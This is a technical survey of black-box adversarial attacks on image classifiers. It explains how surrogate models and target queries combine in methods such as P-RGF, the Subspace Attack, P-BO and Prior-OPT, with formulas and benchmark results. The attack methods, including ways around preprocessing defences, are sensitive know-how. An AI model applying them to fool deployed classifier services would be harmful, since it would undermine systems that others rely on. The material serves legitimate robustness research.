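# Black-box attacks on image classifiers that combine surrogate models with queries

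## Two ways to attack a classifier without seeing inside it

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute such an alteration directly. But many classifiers sit behind a web service that accepts images and returns answers. Attacking one without access to the network's parameters is called a black-box attack.

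Researchers have developed two families of attack for classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a misleading image using a similar network of their own, the surrogate model, and then sends the image to the classifier under attack, the target model. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different images and infers from its answers how to change the image. Hybrid attacks combine a surrogate with queries, mostly to reduce the number of queries.

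### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label and $f(x,y)$ the target's loss, a number that rises as the target's score for the correct class falls. An untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong class, looks for

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x':\ \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} f(x',y).$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to the image. The $\ell_\infty$ norm applies this limit to each pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm applies it to the Euclidean length of the whole change. In a targeted attack, which is harder than an untargeted one, the attacker lowers the loss for one chosen class instead of raising the loss for the correct class.

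When the attacker has access to the network, the standard method is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves the image to the nearest point inside it. The attacker then repeats these steps.

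A black-box attacker can do all of this except compute the gradient, because backpropagation needs the network's parameters. The attacker's remaining options depend on what each query returns. With score-based access, a query returns class scores, from which the attacker can compute $f$ for any image they send. Label-only access returns only the top class.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

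If $f$ can be measured, its slope can be too. The attacker raises the $i$-th input value by a small amount $\sigma$, leaves all the others alone and records the loss, $f_i^{+}$. Lowering the same value by $\sigma$ gives a second loss, $f_i^{-}$. The slope along that one input is then approximately

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f_i^{+}-f_i^{-}}{2\sigma}.$$

This is the finite-difference method, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used it to build a black-box attack. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values, so one full gradient at two queries per value takes 301,056 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore updated small batches of pixels at a time and tried the important ones first. Even so, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, reported that the method needed an average of over two million queries on ImageNet, a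 large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

An attack can succeed with a much less accurate gradient than that. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took single steps along deliberately corrupted gradients. They set a random 20% of the signs correctly and the rest by coin flip, so about 60% were right overall. The step still fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of images.

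Random gradient-free estimation (RGF) exploits this tolerance. Instead of going through the pixels one by one, the attacker draws $q$ random directions $u_i$, each of which changes the entire image a little, and measures the slope along each:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+\sigma u_i,y)-f(x,y)}{\sigma}\,u_i.$$

The average gives a large weight to directions along which the loss rises steeply and a negative weight to those along which it falls. The estimate takes $q+1$ queries whatever the size of the image, but it is less accurate for larger images. In $D$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{q/D}$ when $q$ is small, so 50 random directions on a 224 × 224 image give a cosine of about 0.018, where 1 would be perfect.

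Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a closely related method. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, drew Gaussian perturbations in opposite pairs, $u$ and $-u$, weighted each by the class probability the classifier returned, and used the result in PGD. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images with a median of 11,550 queries. Their label-only version needed a median of 2.7 million. To show how much queries can cost, they cited a commercial image-screening service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500.

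Better sampling alone will not reduce these numbers much. *Prior Convictions* proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least-squares estimation, which is the best possible method if the gradient could be any vector. Any further reduction must come from prior knowledge of the gradient, and Ilyas and colleagues identified two such priors. The time prior is that gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The data prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can estimate one value per $k \times k$ tile, which reduces the number of values to estimate by a factor of $k^2$.

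Their bandit attack uses both priors, neither of which requires a second model. The name comes from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the loss of the move they made. The attacker keeps a guess at the gradient, stored at tile resolution, and carries it over from one step to the next. In each round they perturb the guess in a random direction and in its opposite, use two queries to see which version raises the target's loss more, and shift the guess towards that version. With a cap of 10,000 queries per image, the attack failed on 4.6% of images in the untargeted $\ell_\infty$ test, against 22.2% for NES.

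### Why a surrogate's gradient carries over

A surrogate offers a different kind of advance knowledge. Its owner can compute its gradient exactly, as often as they like, without a single query to the target. How much that is worth depends on the alignment $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treated the loss as approximately linear near $x$ and asked how much the target's loss rises after a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient. Under the $\ell_2$ norm the answer is

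$$\Delta f \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2\,\alpha.$$

An attacker with full access would gain $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, so $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gain that the transfer attack achieves. The gradient's length is a property of the target, so the choice of surrogate does not affect it.

The usual explanation for $\alpha$ being above zero for separately trained networks is that models trained for the same task come to rely on some of the same image features. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) compared the signs of a surrogate's and a target's gradients on handwritten digits. The signs agreed far more often than chance, mainly on the central pixels where the digits are drawn. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a more direct test on 16 pairs of small digit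 classifiers, half trained to have parallel gradients and half perpendicular ones. The median transfer success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. This is good evidence that alignment causes transfer, though only on tiny networks and an easy dataset.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five networks on 100 ImageNet images. Between 61% and 95% of untargeted examples made on one network fooled another, at a fairly heavy distortion. Targeted examples made on a single network almost never carried the chosen label across. The different networks' gradients were close to orthogonal, so even the untargeted examples should not have transferred if the linear formula were a full explanation. Liu and colleagues pointed instead to the networks' decision boundaries, which aligned well.

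Dimension probably explains part of the puzzle too. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so an alignment of 0.05 would be about twenty times better than chance, even though it would look negligible on a plot. Matching it would take about 376 random queries by the $\sqrt{q/D}$ rule.

A transfer attack has no way to recover if the target still labels the finished image correctly. Computing the surrogate's gradient again doesn't help, because the gradient still comes from the surrogate rather than the target. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) attributes the low success rates of transfer attacks to this missing correction step. Its proposed remedy, P-RGF, uses the surrogate's gradient to choose which queries to make.

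### What a hybrid attacker is assumed to have

A hybrid attacker in the score-based setting can query the target for class scores and also has at least one surrogate trained for the same task. Pure transfer attacks need only surrogates and pure query attacks need only the target's answers, so a hybrid attack assumes more access than either. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and warned that new methods often look better than older ones because they assume more access. In one case they gave the older method surrogate models too, and the published claim that the newer method was better no longer held.

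The oldest way to combine a surrogate with queries is to use the queries to train the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, and could see only the labels it returned. They drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, asked the target to label them, and trained a poor first surrogate on the results. Then they shifted each image in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, had the target label the new images, and retrained. Each round doubled the set, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds.

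The final substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled MetaMind's model. For a substitute that started from 150 standard test digits, the figure was 84.24%. Once trained, a substitute can be used to attack any number of images without further queries. But each attack still relies on transfer alone, and the method does not correct an adversarial example that fails. Suya and colleagues also report in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* that substitute training had worked only on very small datasets.

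Their own proposal changes only where the query attack starts. The attacker first runs PGD on a group of surrogates and uses one query to check whether the result fools the target. If it does not, a standard query attack such as NES starts from that failed image and stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the surrogates alone succeeded 3.4% of the time. NES succeeded 100% of the time whether it started from the original image or the failed transfer, but starting from the failed transfer reduced the number of queries per adversarial example from 18,797 to 14,430. On handwritten digits, where 62.8% of examples transferred, the number for another query attack, AutoZOOM, fell from 1,610 to 282.

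The choice of surrogate made a large difference when the target had been trained on adversarial examples, a defense called adversarial training. Against such a target on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary surrogates reduced AutoZOOM's queries by 3.8%, while adversarially trained surrogates reduced them by 20.5%.

Suya and colleagues also considered using the surrogate's gradient to steer the search itself. They found that the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients was close to zero. They took this as evidence against a simple combination and left the idea as an open question.

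Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, had already tried steering, in the label-only setting. They started from the Boundary Attack, which begins with a picture of the desired class and moves it step by step toward the original image, while keeping the target's answer unchanged. At each step it tries random sideways moves. The modification mixes each random move $\eta$ with the surrogate's gradient direction $\eta_{PG}$:

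$$\eta_{biased} = (1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}.$$

The weight $w$ is set by hand, usually at 0.5 or below. Because the random part never disappears, a bad surrogate slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

The gain from the surrogate was modest, though. Brunner and colleagues allowed 15,000 queries for each targeted attack on ImageNet. The unmodified Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% of images, and adding the surrogate raised that to 38%. Replacing pixel-by-pixel noise with smooth noise patterns, without a surrogate, raised success from 33% to 57%. When the attack already used smooth noise and a mask that concentrates changes where the two pictures differ, adding the surrogate raised success from 80% to 85% and left the median query count almost unchanged.

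### How to read the query counts

Most papers limit the number of queries an attack can make per image, and report its success rate and average number of queries. The average should be read alongside the success rate, because many authors average only over the images where the attack succeeds. An attack that fails on every difficult image then gets a low average from the easy ones.

In the untargeted $\ell_\infty$ test in *Prior Convictions*, NES failed on 22.2% of images and the bandit attack with only its time prior failed on 11.6%. The bandit attack averaged slightly more queries per success (1,781, compared with 1,735 for NES) because it also solved harder images. On the images that NES solved, the bandit attack averaged 1,214 queries.

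*Hybrid Batch Attacks* uses a stricter measure, dividing the total number of queries, including those used in failed attacks, by the number of adversarial examples found. If every failed attack in the NES comparison used all 10,000 allowed queries, the result would be about 4,590 queries per adversarial example for NES and 3,090 for the bandit attack.

Many authors prefer medians because a few images that need very many queries barely affect them, but a median can also hide most of the queries an attack makes. In the CIFAR-10 test in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, 63.6% of targeted examples transferred at the first attempt, so the median for the hybrid attack would be one query. The mean for AutoZOOM, counting failures, was 276.

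## P-RGF: random queries tilted toward the surrogate's gradient

Suya and colleagues left surrogate-guided search as an open question because the surrogate's gradient was almost orthogonal to the target's. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues introduced the prior-guided random gradient-free method (P-RGF), which can use even a very small alignment between the two gradients, as long as it is better than chance. P-RGF keeps the RGF estimator but changes the distribution of the random directions.

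### One step of the attack

At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image and scale it to length 1. Call the result $v$. This takes no queries.
2. Use a few queries to estimate the alignment $\alpha$ between $v$ and the target's gradient.
3. Compute a weight $\lambda^*$ between 0 and 1 from $\alpha$, the number of directions $q$ and the dimension $D$.
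4. Draw $q$ directions, each a mixture of $v$ and a random vector orthogonal to it.
5. Query the target along each direction and average the results as in RGF.
6. Take a PGD step along the estimated gradient.

If $\lambda^* = 1$, the attacker skips the sampling and steps along $v$. The formula for the directions is

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{(I - vv^\top)\,\xi_i}{\|(I - vv^\top)\,\xi_i\|_2}.$$

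Here $\xi_i$ is a uniformly random unit vector. The attacker subtracts its component along $v$ and rescales the result to get $r_i$, which is orthogonal to $v$. The weight $\lambda$ is the share of the direction's squared length that lies along $v$. A uniformly random direction has a share of $1/D$ on average, so $\lambda = 1/D$ amounts to ordinary RGF. If $\alpha$ is negative, the attacker flips the sign of $v$, so the formulas below assume $\alpha \ge 0$.

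### The optimal weight

Choosing $\lambda$ requires a measure of how wrong a gradient estimate $\hat g$ is. Cheng and colleagues used

$$L(\hat g) = \min_{b \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|b\,\hat g - \nabla f\|_2^2\,\right],$$

the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the estimate, after rescaling the estimate by the best constant $b$. The rescaling is there because PGD normalises the gradient anyway, so an estimate with the right direction and the wrong length does no harm.

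Their Theorem 1 expresses this error through the matrix $C = \mathbb{E}[u_i u_i^\top]$, which records how much of the sampling goes into each direction. For small $\sigma$,

$$L(\hat g) = \|\nabla f\|_2^2 - \frac{(\nabla f^\top C\,\nabla f)^2}{\left(1-\frac1q\right)\nabla f^\top C^2\,\nabla f + \frac1q\,\nabla f^\top C\,\nabla f}.$$

The first term is the error of an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient, and the fraction is the part that the queries recover. Divided by $\|\nabla f\|_2^2$, the fraction is approximately the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. P-RGF puts a share $\lambda$ of the sampling on $v$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other $D-1$ dimensions. Minimising the error over $\lambda$ then gives

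$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{D+2q-2},\\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2Dq-\alpha^4D(D+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between},\\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{D+2q-2}. \end{cases}$$

In the first case, the surrogate is worse than a random direction, and the attacker ignores it. In the last case, $v$ alone is a better estimate than any mixture. For large images, the upper threshold is close to $\alpha = \sqrt{2q/D}$, about 1.4 times the alignment that $q$ random directions reach alone.

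The weight rises with $\alpha$ because a better surrogate is more reliable. If the surrogate is better than a random direction, the weight falls as $q$ grows, because more random directions provide more information. Tilting them all toward $v$ makes them more alike, which loses some of that information.

### Estimating the alignment

The attacker cannot compute $\alpha = v^\top\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ directly, but the numerator and denominator are single numbers, so estimating them takes far fewer queries than estimating a whole gradient. The numerator is the slope of the loss along $v$, which the attacker can estimate with one query at $x+\sigma v$ once the loss at $x$ is known.

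The length of the gradient takes a trick. For a uniformly random unit vector $w$, the expected value of $(w^\top\nabla f)^2$ is $\|\nabla f\|_2^2/D$, whichever way the gradient points. The attacker can therefore measure the slopes $m_1, \dots, m_S$ along $S$ random directions, at one query each, and compute

$$\|\nabla f\|_2 \approx \sqrt{D \cdot \frac{m_1^2 + \dots + m_S^2}{S}}.$$

Cheng and colleagues set $S = 10$. Ten slopes give almost no information about the gradient's direction but are enough to estimate its length to within roughly 22%. Since the length changes slowly during an attack, they repeated the estimate only every 10 iterations, using an average of one query per iteration.

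### A worked example

Take a 224 × 224 colour image, so $D = 150{,}528$, and let $q = 50$. Random directions alone give an alignment of $\sqrt{q/(D+q-1)} = 0.0182$. Suppose the surrogate has $\alpha = 0.02$. The two thresholds are at $\alpha = 0.0026$ and $\alpha = 0.0256$, so the middle formula applies:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{0.9996 \times 59.25}{6021.1 - 3627.7 - 1} \approx 0.025.$$

Putting this into Theorem 1 gives a combined alignment of 0.0217, slightly better than random directions or the surrogate alone.

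A weight of 0.025 is enough for a surrogate that is slightly better than all 50 queries together, because the component along $v$ is the same in all 50 directions and survives the averaging, while the random components largely cancel. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the alignment would be 0.0201, so the attacker would use 50 queries to get back almost exactly $v$. The weight is also very sensitive to $q$. For the same surrogate, it is 1 at $q = 30$ and 0.007 at $q = 100$.

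When $\alpha$ exceeds 0.0256, the attacker uses $v$ without further sampling, and a step takes about three queries on average instead of about 53. Much of the method's reduction in queries probably comes from these steps, since the mixture itself improves the estimate so little.

An appendix to the 2019 paper describes gradient averaging, a second way to combine the two sources. The attacker runs ordinary RGF, scales the result to length 1 and takes a weighted average of it and $v$, with weights roughly proportional to their alignments. In the example this would reach about 0.027, because the attacker measures the two parts separately. But the algorithm drops the RGF part whenever the weight on $v$ exceeds 0.41. Here the weight would be 0.52, so the attacker would skip the 50 queries and use $v$ alone. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior* (Dong,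 Cheng and colleagues, 2022) treats both versions as forms of P-RGF.

### Adding the image-structure prior

P-RGF can also use the data prior from the bandit attack. The attacker draws the random part of each direction on a coarse grid of 50 × 50 × 3 values and enlarges it to full size, so the search covers $d = 7{,}500$ dimensions instead of $D$. The formula for $\lambda^*$ still has three cases but now depends on $A^2$, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the coarse space. The attacker estimates $A$ the same way, using random coarse directions. Once $\alpha^2 \ge A^2(2q-1)/d$, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient instead of sampling.

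The coarse grid loses any part of the gradient that varies within a tile. With the numbers above, 50 coarse directions still beat 50 full-size ones once the coarse space holds about 5% of the gradient's squared length.

### The ImageNet tests of 2019

Cheng and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 validation images. They used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, set $q = 50$ and allowed at most 10,000 queries per image. The attacks were untargeted, and the $\ell_2$ budget allowed a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

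| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 1,309 (97.7%) | 749 (99.8%) | 673 (99.6%) |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 1,119 (96.5%) | 710 (97.8%) | 635 (98.7%) |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | 1,021 (97.8%) | 624 (99.7%) | 511 (99.3%) |
| P-RGF, λ* | 745 (98.1%) | 331 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) |
| RGF, coarse grid | 910 (99.1%) | 372 (100%) | 429 (99.7%) |
| P-RGF, λ*, coarse grid | 649 (99.1%) | 250 (99.8%) | 232 (99.6%) |

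The success rates of RGF and P-RGF with $\lambda^*$ are close enough that their average query counts can be compared. P-RGF used 43% fewer queries than RGF on Inception-v3 and 61% fewer on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. The coarse grid, which needs no surrogate, reduced queries by 30% on Inception-v3 and 36% on ResNet-50 by itself. Adding the surrogate to the coarse grid saved a further 29% and 46%, respectively.

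Gradient averaging did about as well as P-RGF, with 735 queries on Inception-v3 and 250 on ResNet-50. Fixed weights did worse throughout. In a second test, under the $\ell_\infty$ norm with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a fixed weight of $\lambda = 0.5$ lowered the success rate on Inception-v3 from 94.4% to 85.4% without saving any queries. With $\lambda^*$, the success rate was 93.8%, and the mean number of queries fell from 1,565 to 979.

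The paper also tests P-RGF against three defences that process the image before classifying it, this time using a smoothed version of the surrogate's gradient. P-RGF raised the success rate from 41.5% to 61.4% against JPEG compression, and from 19.5% to 60.4% against random transformations of the image. Against a denoising network, the rate barely rose, from 50.3% to 51.4%. The coarse grid alone reached 83.7% against that network, and adding the surrogate raised this by six points.

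The surrogate was most useful at the start of an attack. On Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues found that its alignment fell over the iterations, and the average $\lambda^*$ fell with it. The combined estimate's alignment stayed higher. This explains part of the problem with fixed weights, since a weight that suits the first steps gives the surrogate too much influence later.

### Using the surrogate's whole loss function

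P-RGF uses only the surrogate's gradient at the current image, which describes the loss in that image's immediate neighbourhood. The surrogate can assign a loss to every image within the perturbation budget, but P-RGF does not use the rest of this information. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes three of P-RGF's five authors, makes this objection and proposes a replacement, P-BO.

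Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the entire loss function, usually a Gaussian process. For each image the attacker has not yet tried, the model gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty. The attacker queries the image for which the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty is highest, adds the answer to the data and updates the model. Normally the model starts from a prediction of zero everywhere. P-BO starts from the surrogate's loss $f'$, so after $T$ queries the prediction is

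$$\mu_T(x) = f'(x) + k_T(x)^\top K_T^{-1}(y_T - y'_T).$$

The vectors $y_T$ and $y'_T$ hold the target's and the surrogate's losses on the images queried so far. $K_T$ and $k_T(x)$ describe how closely those images are related, under the model, to one another and to $x$, respectively. The second term is therefore a correction interpolated from the surrogate's past errors.

This can make the search worse. The bound on how far the search falls short of the best image is proportional to $\|f-f'\|_k$, a measure of the size and roughness of the difference between the two functions. Without a surrogate, the bound is proportional to $\|f\|_k$. For two linear functions of equal steepness, the surrogate improves the bound only if the cosine between their gradients is at least 0.5, and an $\alpha$ of 0.02 is far below that. P-BO therefore multiplies $f'$ by a weight and refits the weight to the query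 results after every query.

On ImageNet, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate again but a cap of 1,000 queries, P-BO succeeded on 91.4% of images against Inception-v3, compared with 72.9% for P-RGF. But Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate reached 89.2%, so most of the improvement over P-RGF came from the change of search method. The surrogate mainly cut the mean number of queries, from 169 to 115. With the weight fixed at 1, success dropped to 60.8%, well below the rate without a surrogate.

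The surrogate helped more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, P-BO needed 15 queries on average, compared with 55 for P-RGF and 83 for plain Bayesian optimisation. The first ten queries were random and the median was 11, so at least half the successful attacks needed no more than one query chosen with the surrogate's help, which is close to a transfer attack. The fitted weights are consistent with this difference between the datasets. By the fifth iteration they were around 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet.

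### What theory guarantees

Theorem 1 concerns the accuracy of one gradient estimate and doesn't show that an attack built from such estimates reaches its goal sooner. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, linked accuracy to convergence speed for smooth convex functions. They proved that the guaranteed progress of each step is proportional to the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, so doubling that quantity halves the bound on the number of steps.

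They analysed a different estimator from the 2019 one. The attacker makes $v$ and the $q$ random directions mutually orthogonal, measures the slope along each separately, and adds up the directions weighted by their slopes. The result is the projection of the true gradient onto the space that these directions span, which is the best estimate anyone can construct from those measurements. Its expected squared cosine is

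$$\alpha^2 + \frac{q}{D-1}\,(1-\alpha^2).$$

This is never less than $q/D$, the value for RGF. Even a useless surrogate therefore does not lower the guaranteed rate per step, though it adds one query per step. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a weight for $v$, because the measured slope along $v$ determines how much of it enters the estimate. In the worked example, the formula gives an alignment of 0.027, and the bound on the number of steps would be lower than with random directions alone by a factor of about 2.2.

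The guarantee applies only loosely to real attacks. It assumes a convex function and no limit on the search region, whereas an attacker optimizes a neural network's loss within a perturbation budget. It also doesn't predict $\alpha$ for a given surrogate. The paper's attack experiment used no surrogate and took the previous step's gradient estimate as the prior. In targeted attacks on 500 handwritten digits, this lowered the median number of queries from 777 to 484.

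### When the target returns only a label

P-RGF measures small changes in the loss, so it needs class scores. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the projection idea to label-only access. It builds on ray search, in which the attacker looks for the direction $\theta$ with the shortest distance, $g(\theta)$, from the original image to a misclassified one. Unlike the labels, this distance varies smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can estimate its gradient. However, computing each value of $g$ takes a binary search with many queries.

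An older method, Sign-OPT, avoids most of these queries by checking only whether a small change of direction makes the distance to the boundary longer or shorter. This check takes one query. The attacker goes the old distance in the new direction, and if the target still returns the correct label, the boundary must be further away.

To add a surrogate, the attacker finds the point where the ray crosses the surrogate's own decision boundary and computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss there. Ma and colleagues proved that this is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's version of $g$. Their main method, Prior-OPT, then spends its queries unevenly. It uses cheap one-query signs to merge all the random directions into a single vector, and measures precise slopes only along that vector and the surrogate's gradient. For one surrogate, the expected squared alignment is

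$$\alpha^2 + \frac{1-\alpha^2}{D-1}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-2)+1\right).$$

In the worked example, this gives an alignment of 0.025, compared with 0.015 for Sign-OPT. A simpler variant, Prior-Sign-OPT, also uses one-query signs for the surrogate's gradient. This saves queries but gives even a very good surrogate no more weight than a random direction.

Ma and colleagues measured the average $\ell_2$ distance between adversarial images and their originals, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a fixed number of queries. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 with 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached 8.8, while Prior-OPT reached 4.0 with one surrogate and 3.1 with two. The method of Brunner and colleagues, which weights the surrogate by hand, reached a smaller distance than single-surrogate Prior-OPT after 1,000 queries (38.8 against 49.3) but a larger one after 10,000 (14.2 against 4.0).

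The result depended heavily on the surrogate. When the target was a vision transformer and the only surrogate was ResNet-50, a quite different convolutional network, Prior-OPT finished at 5.2, slightly worse than Sign-OPT's 4.6. Adding ConViT, a transformer-based surrogate, lowered this to 3.6. Prior-OPT did less well in targeted attacks. On Inception-v4, with 20,000 queries and one surrogate, it finished at 19.8, worse than Sign-OPT's 16.3, while Prior-Sign-OPT reached 11.7.

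## The Subspace Attack and TREMBA: searching a smaller space built from surrogates

P-RGF uses a surrogate to favour one direction, but its random sampling still covers the whole image or a coarse version of it. Two other methods from 2019, the Subspace Attack and TREMBA, use surrogates to build a much smaller space and search only inside it. Searching fewer dimensions takes fewer queries, provided the smaller space contains a perturbation that fools the target.

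As with P-RGF's coarse grid, searching a $d$-dimensional subspace helps only if the subspace contains more than a fraction $d/D$ of the gradient's squared length. A random subspace contains exactly that fraction on average, so searching it gives the attacker no advantage.

### Surrogate gradients against random directions

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, first tested random subspaces. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, they drew a fixed set of random orthogonal directions and ran the bandit attack using only combinations of them, with a cap of 2,000 queries. Beyond about 500 directions, the failure rate and query counts barely changed. With 2,000 directions, the attack failed on about 10% of images, much as it did in the full space. An attacker can therefore ignore most of the dimensions, but ignoring them at random saves almost no queries.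 Godfrey (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, similarly found that attack success dropped significantly only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the input's dimensions.

Yan and colleagues then replaced the random directions with the gradients of up to nine surrogates. The attack failed much less often than with the same number of random directions, and the target's true gradient lay closer to the space spanned by the surrogates' gradients. The conference version of the paper adds a comparison between computing the gradients once, at the original image, and recomputing them at every step. Recomputing them lowered the failure rate, so the final attack does this. One of the paper's reviewers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019) objected that the name "subspace attack" is misleading because the directions change as the image changes.

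### One iteration of the Subspace Attack

The attacker keeps a running estimate $g$ of the target's gradient, which starts at zero. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Pick one of the surrogates at random.
2. Switch off a random share $p$ of its hidden units, a technique called dropout, and compute the gradient of its loss at the current image $x$. Call this gradient $u$.
3. Form $g + \tau u$ and $g - \tau u$, where $\tau$ is a small constant, and scale each to length 1. Call the results $g_+$ and $g_-$.
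4. Query the target at $x + \sigma g_+$ and at $x + \sigma g_-$.
5. Update the estimate, with a learning rate $\eta_g$:

$$g \leftarrow g + \eta_g\,\frac{f(x+\sigma g_+,y)-f(x+\sigma g_-,y)}{\tau\sigma}\,u.$$

6. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of $g$, then clip the image to the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range.

This is the bandit attack with a surrogate's gradient in place of the random direction. It takes two queries per iteration, whereas a P-RGF step with 50 random directions takes about 53. Every update adds a multiple of a surrogate's gradient, so $g$ is always a weighted sum of the surrogate gradients computed so far. The target's outputs determine only the weights. If the target's loss falls along $u$, the weight is negative and the attacker moves in the opposite direction.

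The attacker uses only one surrogate's gradient at each step, because calculating all of them and searching their whole span takes much longer. Yan and colleagues borrowed this approach from coordinate descent, which improves one coordinate at a time. One surrogate per step is enough because $g$ retains what the attacker learned from the others. Different networks' gradients are also nearly orthogonal, so an adjustment along one should disturb the others very little. When Yan and colleagues used all five surrogates' gradients at every step on CIFAR-10, the mean number of queries was 389, against 392 with one gradient per step, and the failure rate was 0.3% either way.

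### What dropout adds

A few surrogates provide only a few directions at each image. If the target's gradient is almost orthogonal to all of them, the queries return nearly equal losses and the attacker learns little. Yan and colleagues tried adding random vectors to the set, which did not help much. Dropout, which switches off random units in a network, worked better. The network can still classify reasonably well, so its gradient is still informative, and each random choice of units gives a different gradient. In ResNet-type surrogates, Yan and colleagues also skipped whole blocks of layers at random.

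The dropout share starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.01 per iteration until it reaches its maximum of 0.5 after 45 iterations, or 90 queries. Images that are easy to attack therefore get gradients close to those of the intact surrogate, and the attacker explores more widely only if the attack takes longer.

Yan and colleagues tested the effect with five surrogates (AlexNet and four VGG networks) against a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. They also varied the images used to train the surrogates. Each cell in the table gives the mean and median number of queries and the failure rate. As in all their results, the mean and median cover only successful attacks.

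| Surrogates' training images | No dropout | Dropout up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, none from the target's training set | 519 / 48 / 9.6% | 392 / 60 / 0.3% |
| 10,000, none from the target's training set | 239 / 16 / 3.2% | 212 / 22 / 0.3% |
| 50,000, the target's own training set | 59 / 12 / 1.4% | 111 / 14 / 0.2% |

In the last row, the mean number of queries nearly doubles with dropout, partly because the attack now solves harder images. If each failed attack used all 10,000 allowed queries, the average over all images would be 198 without dropout and 131 with it. The quality of the surrogates matters more than their number. With dropout and 2,000 training images, the attack using a single VGG-19 surrogate needed a mean of 400 queries and failed on 0.6% of images, almost as good as with all five surrogates.

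### Results of the Subspace Attack

For the main tests, Yan and colleagues used the weaker surrogates, which were trained on images that the target had not seen. Against the wide residual network, the Subspace Attack needed a median of 60 queries, compared with 266 for the bandit attack, and its failure rate was 0.3% instead of 1.2%. The mean fell less, from 713 to 392, because some images still needed many queries.

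The improvement on ImageNet was similar, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and three small ResNets as surrogates. On Inception-v3, the median number of queries fell from 222 to 96, the mean from 887 to 462, and the failure rate from 4.2% to 1.1%. The failure rate on PNAS-Net also fell, from 12.1% to 4.2%, even though its architecture came from an automated search and is quite unlike a ResNet.

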